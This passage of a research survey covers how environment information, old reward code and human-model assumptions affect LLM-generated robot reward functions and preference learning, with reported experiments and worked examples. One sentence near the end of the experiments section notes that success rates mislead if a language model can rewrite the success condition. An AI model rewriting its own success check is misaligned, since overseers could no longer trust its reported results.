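| Reference to the current goal | "the other items on the floor" | Code with the current reward function | Argued |
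| Reference to the last run | "this exact move" | A record of the run | Argued; the ablation may have removed this record, but it also removed the rewriting |
| Change in speed | "go slower, that's stressful to watch" | The speed of the last run, and some idea of how much slower | Argued |
| Reference to appearance | Light-coloured items in one bin | An image, or common knowledge about the objects | Argued |
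| Pause that leaves no trace | Pause 2 cm above the ball, then continue | A memory variable in the reward and the policy's observations | Failure without it tested; the fix argued |
| Order of subtasks that leaves no trace | Finish one kind of supply before switching | The previous subtask | Tested, by Qian and colleagues |
| Change to the scene | Move a bin | Permission to edit the scene's code | Argued |
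| Property with no variable | Keep the wet gripper off the cup | A new measurement | Argued |
| Ambiguous even in context | – | More information from the person | Argued |

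## Whether more environment information improves the reward

Including more than the minimum information needed to ground a request might improve the reward, because the language model would have less to guess. If the prompt doesn't specify which way the y-axis points or how fast the arm usually moves, the model has to fill in the gap. *ERFSL* (2026), which designs rewards for several objectives at once, makes use of this. When the description of the environment is incomplete, the language model creates the variables it needs and prompts the user to complete them.

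Extra detail might also make the reward worse. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a compact description in Python classes, like Text2Reward's, to cut redundant information. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, point out that source code may be badly written or too complex to use effectively. If the code includes an old reward function, mistakes in that function can carry over into the new one.

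These expectations are compatible, because an extra line in a prompt can supply a missing fact or distract by repeating a known one. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that add or remove a single kind of detail.

### Event descriptions in two gridworlds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, ran such an experiment with two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to search the rooms along a corridor for a key, then unlock a door to reach the object it needs. The environment gives a reward only for completing the task, so an agent that explores at random rarely earns any. Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore wrote a reward function with extra points for intermediate steps, and revised it up to three times after short training runs.

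The reward function could read the agent's position, what it was carrying, the number of steps so far and a field called `event_text`, which described the latest event in words. One function added a bonus when this text contained "opened door". For the ablation, Wang and colleagues removed `event_text` from both the prompt and the running environment.

| Task | Success with event descriptions | Success without them |
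|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| KeyCorridor | 55.2% | 86.8% |

Each figure is an average over five random seeds, and each seed had its own generated reward function.

In DoorKey, the event text was mostly redundant because a change in what the agent carried already showed that it had picked up the key. In KeyCorridor, success was 31.6 points higher without the event text. After inspecting the generated functions, Wang and colleagues suggest that event text can lead the model to write over-specific rules. The functions written without event text relied more on position and on what the agent carried.

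They also caution that the model generated the rewards for each condition independently. The 86.8% doesn't replicate the 86.7% in their main experiment, because that experiment kept the event text. With the event text, the method succeeded 86.7% of the time with ten seeds but 55.2% with five. In other reruns of three to five seeds, the unchanged method scored 71%, 53%, 40% and 35% on KeyCorridor. Success fell from 71% to 18% when the researchers removed a warning that could not have appeared in those runs.

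Chance can therefore produce a 32-point gap on this task. The ablation is reasonable evidence that the event descriptions weren't necessary, but weak evidence that they were harmful.

In another comparison from the same paper, success was higher with more detail. With a short summary of the interface, Haiku's first reward functions led to 58.3% success on DoorKey and 31.2% on KeyCorridor. With a longer prompt that listed all seven actions by number and explained the agent's observations and every available field, success was 79.2% and 52.1%. The longer prompt also included advice on reward design, and the results varied widely between seeds, so the extra facts may not explain the whole difference. They did prevent errors in using the interface. With the short summary, the model sometimes misread the action numbers, for instance treating "turn left" as a direction of travel, or used fields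 that the summary didn't list. With the longer prompt, an automatic check found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in any of the evaluated functions.

Wang and colleagues say their experiments don't establish whether the method applies to rewards based on human preferences. In both tasks, the goal was fixed and the environment could check whether the agent had reached it.

### Plain-language descriptions and class names

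A prompt usually combines code with prose, and the prose may matter more. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a *world model*, a program that predicts how an environment responds to each action, including what the agent will see and what reward it will get. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent can't observe the full state.) The prompt contained a plain-language description, a few recorded runs and a code scaffold that listed the variables and their types, with comments and templates.

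The researchers removed parts of this prompt in a game called Block, where a gripper moves along a row of stacks and can see only the stack in front of it and the block it is holding. They compared each program with the real game in all 423,360 combinations of state and action, and called it exact if it was right every time.

| Change to the prompt | Programs | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 36% |
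| Comments removed from the code | 10 | 0%, though 70% predicted every movement correctly |
| Description replaced by a neutral sentence | 10 | 10%, and only 30% ran at all |
| Class names replaced by generic ones | 20 | 55% |

Six and colleagues conclude that replacing the description did the most harm, while renaming the classes had no detectable effect. The samples are very small. Even if the description had no effect on exactness, a gap at least as large as the one between 36% and 10%, in the same direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. The baseline is also unstable, since 44 of 50 programs were exact in another set of single calls for the same game.

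Removing the comments led to no exact programs, but only because the reward function returned its result in the wrong format. This error is usually easy to catch by running the code.

Other names, those of objects and environments, do seem to matter. Replacing them with uninformative labels lowered scores across the MiniGrid tasks. Removing the description entirely lowered the average score from 0.59 to 0 in a world with lava and from 0.58 to 0.38 in one called Corners. The runs without a description used only three seeds.

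A missing fact also matters more when it changes the best action. Neither the description nor the recorded runs for Block showed what happens when the gripper tries to move past the end of the row. In the real game the gripper stays in place, but in some programs it reappeared at the other end. Every episode with one of these programs scored zero, because the agent tried a shortcut that didn't exist. Episodes with an exact program averaged 0.257.

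In the lava world, half of the final programs were wrong too. They blocked the agent from entering the lava, but in the real game entering it ends the episode. These programs still averaged 0.457, compared with 0.514 for the exact ones, because the agent should avoid the lava under either rule.

These experiments test generated models of an environment, not human preferences. A program can correctly predict every movement of the gripper without including any information about where a particular person wants the blocks.

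### The offset that ROSETTA copied

Old reward code records the current goal, but in ROSETTA it also preserved the stray offset that made the robot reach above the apple.

The first reward function set the target 0.1 metres above the apple, with a comment that this let the robot approach from above. In the next function, the language model rewrote the line to list the three coordinates separately, but kept both the mistaken offset and the comment. The comment may have made this more likely by making the offset look deliberate.

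An invented example shows why the offset matters. If the reward for approaching the target is 1 − tanh(5d), as in the earlier code for the two bins, where d is the distance to the target, a gripper at a target 0.1 metres above the apple's centre earns the full 1, while a gripper at the centre earns only 1 − tanh(0.5), or 0.54. Training would favour a position from which the gripper can't pick up the apple, unless the robot happened to find the larger bonus for success.

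The robot's success in the first round made the old code look reliable, but in the second round its success rate was zero.

Leaving the old reward function out of the prompt would avoid inherited mistakes, but the system would then need another record of the current goal, such as a one-sentence summary. Alternatively, the prompt could keep the old code and add evidence of how it performed. In one DoorKey run by Wang and colleagues, the first reward function gave the agent a small reward for every step it held the key. A short training run reached only 29% success. The next prompt contained the old code, these results and a warning against rewards for every step, and the model removed the key-holding reward. Success rose to 67% in the next short run, and the final version reached 99% after full training. Such evidence might not have helped ROSETTA, because its faulty code had just produced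 a success.

### A walking speed without an explanation

*Residual Reward Models* gave the language model the environment's source file, with only the benchmark's own reward removed. The researchers didn't summarise the file because they wanted the model to select the relevant details. They asked GPT-5 for a reward that would make the simulated walker "walk normally". The file included constants for a walking speed of 1 metre per second and a standing height of 1.2 metres.

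GPT-5 returned this formula, where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the torso and u measures how upright it is, from −1 to 1:

R = exp(−½((v − 1)/0.25)²) + 0.5 × (u + 1)/2 + 0.5 × exp(−½((h − 1.2)/0.2)²)

The first term is largest at 1 m/s and falls at lower or higher speeds. The benchmark instead multiplies a posture score by (5m + 1)/6, where m increases with speed up to 1 m/s and stays at 1 above that speed. The next table compares the two for a walker that is fully upright at the right height.

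| Speed | Generated reward (maximum 2) | Benchmark's reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| 1 m/s | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 2 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The generated reward scores walking at 2 m/s no higher than standing still. The source file gave the number 1 without specifying whether it was a target or a minimum. Writing "at least 1 metre per second" would have made this clear.

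GPT-5's interpretation isn't obviously wrong for a human request, though. Someone who asks a robot to walk normally might well dislike it if the robot started jogging, and the source file couldn't show whether they would.

The other flaws do not come from missing facts. Standing still earns half the maximum reward, and speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds only about 0.001, compared with 0.08 under the benchmark's reward. The robot therefore has almost no incentive to start walking early in training.

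To test whether an unrefined reward was a useful starting point for learning from comparisons, the researchers sampled five candidate rewards and kept the one that executed best, without refining it. On the two locomotion tasks, this reward led to slower learning than a simple reward for staying upright. On the simulated robot-arm tasks, however, rewards that GPT-5 wrote in the same way were the best of the three starting points tested. Rewards written with access to the source file can evidently be good or bad.

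### Rewards without source code: LEARN-Opt

A written description can also replace the source code. *PROF* (2025) generates reward code from descriptions of the environment, and Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt works without source code in the prompt. LEARN-Opt starts with a one-sentence objective and a text that explains what the controlled system is, what each number in its observations and actions means, and how an episode starts and ends. For balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the text lists four observations, the pole's target angle of zero, and the tilt at which the episode ends.

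LEARN-Opt also has no ready-made measure of success. The language model, GPT-4.1 nano in the main tests, writes eight reward functions per round, along with separate programs that evaluate the resulting behaviour. Three of these programs vote on the best reward function, which the model then revises over five rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka, which received source code and the true measure of success. They also tested a version of LEARN-Opt that received the true measure, which allows a closer comparison between a description and source code. Each cell below gives the best of ten runs, followed by the average, after retraining with new random seeds.

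| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with the true measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.8 | 4.5 / 5.0 | 3.4 / 5.6 | 3.4 / 6.9 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Four-legged "ant", speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 7.01 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 5.14 / 4.53 |
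| Opening a cabinet, share of steps with it open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.16 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, but its average was better on only two. When both systems had the true measure, LEARN-Opt's average was better on four. The two systems also differ in their prompts and in how they revise rewards, so the format of the information may not explain these results. Every average in the table is worse than the default reward's. Matching the best runs would require several attempts and some way to recognise the best one.

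Eureka did especially badly at opening the cabinet. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute this to a gap between the stated objective and the information in the source code. One possible mismatch is that the task's objective was to open a cabinet door, but its measure of success was how far a drawer had opened.

The LEARN-Opt researchers adapted its descriptions from public documentation and added information from the environments' source code, so somebody had already read the code and picked out the relevant facts. The experiment therefore suggests that a prompt doesn't need source code if it contains a good summary, but not that such a summary is easy to write without the code.

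### What a test on human preferences would vary

The details that helped in these tests mostly explained what something meant, such as the goal of the game or the action each number stood for. The clearest harm came when a model copied an earlier decision without checking it. None of these experiments varied the environment information while people judged whether a robot had done what they asked. Removing ROSETTA's grounding module changed how the system interpreted requests, but left the environment code in the prompt.

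A controlled test would change one kind of detail at a time and keep the requests, the language model and the training the same. Qian and colleagues took a similar precaution when they compared flat and hierarchical rewards, using the same environment code for every type of reward. For the arm with the two bins, the comparisons might look like this:

| Two versions of the prompt | What the comparison would test | A suitable request |
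|---|---|---|
| Source code, or a description with the same facts | Format | "Put the ball in the left bin" |
| The speed variable alone, or with the arm's usual range | A missing fact | "Move more slowly" |
| The current goal in one sentence, or the same sentence with the old reward code | Inherited decisions | "No, the other one" |
| The objects on the table, or those plus 20 irrelevant ones | Distraction | "Keep the gripper away from the cup" |

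The test would need many generated rewards for each version of the prompt. On DoorKey, Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. They attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward function, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. Repeating the training with one reward function would therefore reveal little about the prompt. The interface ablation used five reward functions, but if success rates varied as much as on KeyCorridor, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, each version of the prompt would need about 28 for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

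The people who made the requests should also rate the resulting videos without knowing which prompt produced them. Success rates alone would be misleading if the language model could rewrite the success condition.

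## Preferences that stay ambiguous, and when a robot should ask

A more detailed prompt can't settle what a person wants if everything the robot has recorded fits several preferences equally well. Some requests in the ROSETTA study were ambiguous even in context, and several different preferences could explain why a room is tidy. Mathematical results show that some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited recordings of behaviour, unless the robot also assumes something about how people choose.

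### One toss, two rewards

Suppose a person is controlling the arm with the two bins. They can toss the ball towards the left bin or leave it on the table, and half of all tosses miss and land on the floor. Two invented reward functions explain what they do equally well:

| Reward function | Ball in bin | Ball on floor | Ball left on table | Average for a toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
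| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Someone who maximises average reward will toss the ball under either function, so even a thousand demonstrations would fit both. The difference would matter if the arm got a better gripper and 90% of tosses landed in the bin. A toss would then average 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and a robot that had learned B would leave the ball on the table.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Demonstrations can't rule out changes like the one from A to B, which keep each action's average reward the same. As a result, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever actions have different effects in a new environment, even if the differences are as small as those between a simulator and a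 real robot.

In a single environment, the ambiguity is usually harmless. A and B both recommend tossing, and most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied provide enough information to find the best policy. Comparisons between finished runs can separate A from B, since a person with reward A would usually prefer a run that ends in the bin to one that ends on the floor.

Some inconsistency in people's choices helps a robot learn how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Suppose the bin is worth 1, the floor 0, and the table either 0.3 or 0.7. A perfectly consistent person would rank the three outcomes in the same order either way, so the ranking wouldn't tell the robot which value is right. The robot needs to know, because a toss with equal chances of landing in the bin or on the floor is better than the table at 0.3 and worse at 0.7. Someone whose choices follow the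 Bradley-Terry model with β at 1 would choose the table over the floor 57% of the time if it is worth 0.3 and 67% if it is worth 0.7. With enough answers, the robot could tell the two apart.

These results assume a finite, fully observable environment, unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model predicts. The strong result about new environments also requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome. A robot can reduce the ambiguity by combining different kinds of data or by observing the person in several environments. Watching them use the better gripper would rule out one of A and B.

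Economists have a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that how often someone takes each action reveals only the differences between the actions' long-run values. Without further restrictions, many combinations of rewards, beliefs and patience fit the same behaviour.

### When people make mistakes

So far, the person has been good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. If someone always puts the ball in the left bin, at least three descriptions fit:

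- They want it in the left bin and plan well.
- They want it anywhere but the left bin and plan as badly as possible.
- They want nothing in particular and use the left bin out of habit.

Every reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the robot knows what the person would do in every state. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

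Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The habit explanation is little longer than a description of the behaviour, and reversing both the reward and the planner in an explanation barely lengthens it. A realistic account of human error would be much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point but don't prove it. They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't learn these from observation alone.

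This is a decisive argument against learning preferences without any assumptions. But people routinely work out what others want, and nobody would seriously consider that the other person might be planning as badly as possible. Robot designers need to know how strong the assumptions have to be and what happens when they are wrong.

### What the assumptions cost

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows the true reward for some tasks. They tested this in small gridworlds with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, some short-sighted, overconfident or tempted by nearby rewards. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a robot could earn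 by planning with the inferred reward.

| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | 67.0% |
| Chooses better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, starting from near-optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, with neither | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the assumption of near-optimality. The flexible methods also had drawbacks, since they used 8,000 demonstrations and the neural network that imitated the planner introduced its own errors. When an exact calculation that assumed optimal choices replaced the network, the result was 98% for an optimal demonstrator but only 9% for one who chose noisily.

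Real people won't match any model exactly, so the size of the resulting error is important. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model of the person can lead to a very large error in the reward. The proof uses a demonstrator whose biases occur at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring limit:

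expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

Here c measures how sharply the probability of a choice falls as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The condition is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. This condition often seems reasonable, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

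They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the model of their behaviour became more accurate, so did the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that the data can identify the reward.

A person's bias can help reveal their preferences if the robot knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever they want, whereas an optimistic one risks it and heads for the reward they value more. But a limitation the robot doesn't recognise can be very misleading. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly evaluate a cheaper package, which leads an unaware robot to conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging.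 In the most extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of the true reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody will realistically eliminate ambiguity or errors in the human model, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Reasonable assumptions can still make a robot's best guess much better than chance.

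### What "the JetBlue flight" reveals

Language can narrow the possibilities further because people choose their words as well as their actions. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* models the probability of an utterance u from someone with preferences θ as a mixture:

P(u | θ) = α × P_action(u | θ) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The action part is high if u picks out the available option that someone with preferences θ would want. The reward part is high if u describes θ itself. α is 0.5 in the experiments.

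Suppose a traveller is equally likely to like JetBlue or expensive flights, and asks for "the JetBlue flight". If that flight is also the most expensive, both kinds of traveller want it. Suppose each would identify it by airline half the time, so the action part is 0.5 for both. If the reward part is 0.9 for someone who likes JetBlue and 0.1 for someone who likes expensive flights, averaging the two parts gives 0.7 and 0.3. The chance that the traveller likes JetBlue therefore rises from 50% to 70%.

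If the JetBlue flight were instead the cheapest, someone who likes expensive flights wouldn't want it, so the action part of their mixture would fall to zero and the mixture to 0.05. The same words would then raise the chance that the traveller likes JetBlue to 0.7/0.75, or 93%. Similarly, a request for the left bin would be stronger evidence of a preference for it if the right bin were closer.

The researchers tested the model with 2,568 utterances from an online game. One player received random preferences over eight features, such as airline and price, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. Their partner could guess the best flight or ask for another description, and earned more for guessing correctly without asking. The next table shows how often the inferred preferences correctly predicted the best flight in new sets of three, where random guessing would score 33%.

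| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The flight that the words picked out | 52.8% |
| The words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of three of the eight preferences | 60.2% |

Most of the gain came from the players' words, which helped most in early rounds, when players mentioned the features they cared about most. The flights they wanted kept providing new information in later rounds. The test used the games in which players communicated best, so ordinary conversations might be harder to interpret.

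This is good evidence that a request can reveal more than the immediate goal, but the task had no robot. The players chose from a short list with known features, whereas a person talking to a robot arm rarely sees the other trajectories the arm could have taken. The players were also assigned their preferences, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to want.

### What one answer is worth

When the words and the options still leave two possibilities, the robot can ask. Suppose the arm considers the left and right bins equally likely, and the person's answer is right 90% of the time. They say "left". By Bayes' rule,

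P(left | "left") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Bits measure how much uncertainty the answer removed. With probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, so the answer gives about 0.53 bits. A perfectly reliable answer would give the full bit, and one that is right 70% of the time would give only 0.12.

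### Choosing what to ask

A robot with many uncertain features can use the same measure to choose its questions, but it will choose poorly if its starting belief is wrong. For example, a person teaching an arm to carry coffee might concentrate on the laptop and forget their own distance from the mug. The robot could then become confident in a mistaken weight for that distance and need its first few questions to correct it.

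*Asking Smarter Questions* uses comparisons between two runs and tries to avoid this waste in four steps:

1. *Sort the features.* A statistical test from earlier work, based on variance, separates features that the demonstrations taught well from those they left unspecified. GPT-5.2 also judges ten times whether each feature matters to the task, and a majority vote removes irrelevant ones, such as distance to an apple.
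2. *Correct the belief.* The robot summarises its belief about the weights as a bell curve in several dimensions. It keeps this belief for well-taught features, treats all weights as equally plausible for unspecified ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero.
3. *Choose a comparison.* The robot picks the two runs whose comparison should provide the most information. Most of its uncertainty now concerns the unspecified features, so the runs tend to differ in those.
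4. *Direct the person's attention.* The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on it. It then treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone.

The simulations used two scenes in which an arm carried coffee or a sharp utensil. Each scene had four relevant and four irrelevant features, and the demonstrations left one or two of the relevant features unspecified. Across 20 combinations, correcting the belief improved the reward of the chosen trajectories over standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

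Directing attention to a named feature had mixed results in simulation. With one unspecified feature, performance peaked early and then declined. The answers concerned only that feature, so they couldn't show how to balance it against the others. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the other weights shrank.

Twelve people then tried the coffee task, answering ten questions about each of two unspecified features. Correcting the belief and directing attention each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them worked best. Directing attention also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer it, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

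The study provides good evidence about steps 2 to 4 but doesn't test step 1, because the robot received the correct list of unspecified features. The researchers also gave participants the four objectives, and the demonstrations came from a simulated person. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work with people's own preferences.

The researchers also ran some of the learned behaviour on a real robot arm carrying a knife near a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm carried the knife much closer to it with standard active learning than with the new method, even after ten questions.

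### Asking or acting

Whether a robot should ask depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a question takes the person 2 seconds and a ball in the wrong bin takes 10 seconds to fix. If two bins are equally likely to be correct, acting at once wastes 5 seconds on average. Asking first takes 2 seconds and leaves a 10% chance of a 10-second fix, for an average of 3 seconds.

After the answer "left", the robot shouldn't ask just once more before acting, because another answer couldn't improve its choice of bin. A second "left" would leave its plan unchanged, and "right" would make the two bins equally likely again. The extra answer would still provide 0.21 bits on average, so information in bits is a poor guide to when to stop asking, though it is useful for comparing questions.

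Asking two more questions and following the majority of the three answers would reduce the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2.8%, if the answers are independent. The two questions take 4 seconds in total, so they are worthwhile only if a mistake is worse than losing about 56 seconds. The extra questions might be worthwhile before the arm carries a knife past a cat, but not before it moves a ball.

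Answering questions also takes effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared its participants with a separate group who had corrected a robot by moving its heavy arm. Comparing videos was far less physically demanding, scoring 3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparing videos and 24.2 for moving the arm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Without the physical part, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7, so there is little evidence that comparing videos takes much less mental effort.

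The calculation for three answers also assumes independent errors. Someone who has misunderstood which bin the robot calls "left" will probably give the same wrong answer every time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Rewording a question or reordering its two options may therefore be more useful than repeating it.

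Sometimes a person is still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies this case. If the person's choices improve enough over time, a robot can do nearly as well by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee learning how much the person values each option if it assumes only that their choices improve in this way, so the robot may learn someone's favourite without learning what they would accept instead.

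Early answers can then mislead the robot. If someone says "left" three times, sees the result and changes their mind, a robot that gives every answer equal weight needs to hear "right" three times before it considers both options equally likely again. It would do better to give more weight to what people say after seeing the behaviour.

For preferences like these, showing the behaviour may work better than asking about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated videos because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would have left only acceptable behaviour to compare, and people also need to see behaviour they would reject. Without a simulator, the robot can still try something and watch the reaction, as long as the result is easy to undo. For example, it can take a ball back out of the wrong bin, but it should ask before carrying a knife past a cat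 because an injury can't be undone.
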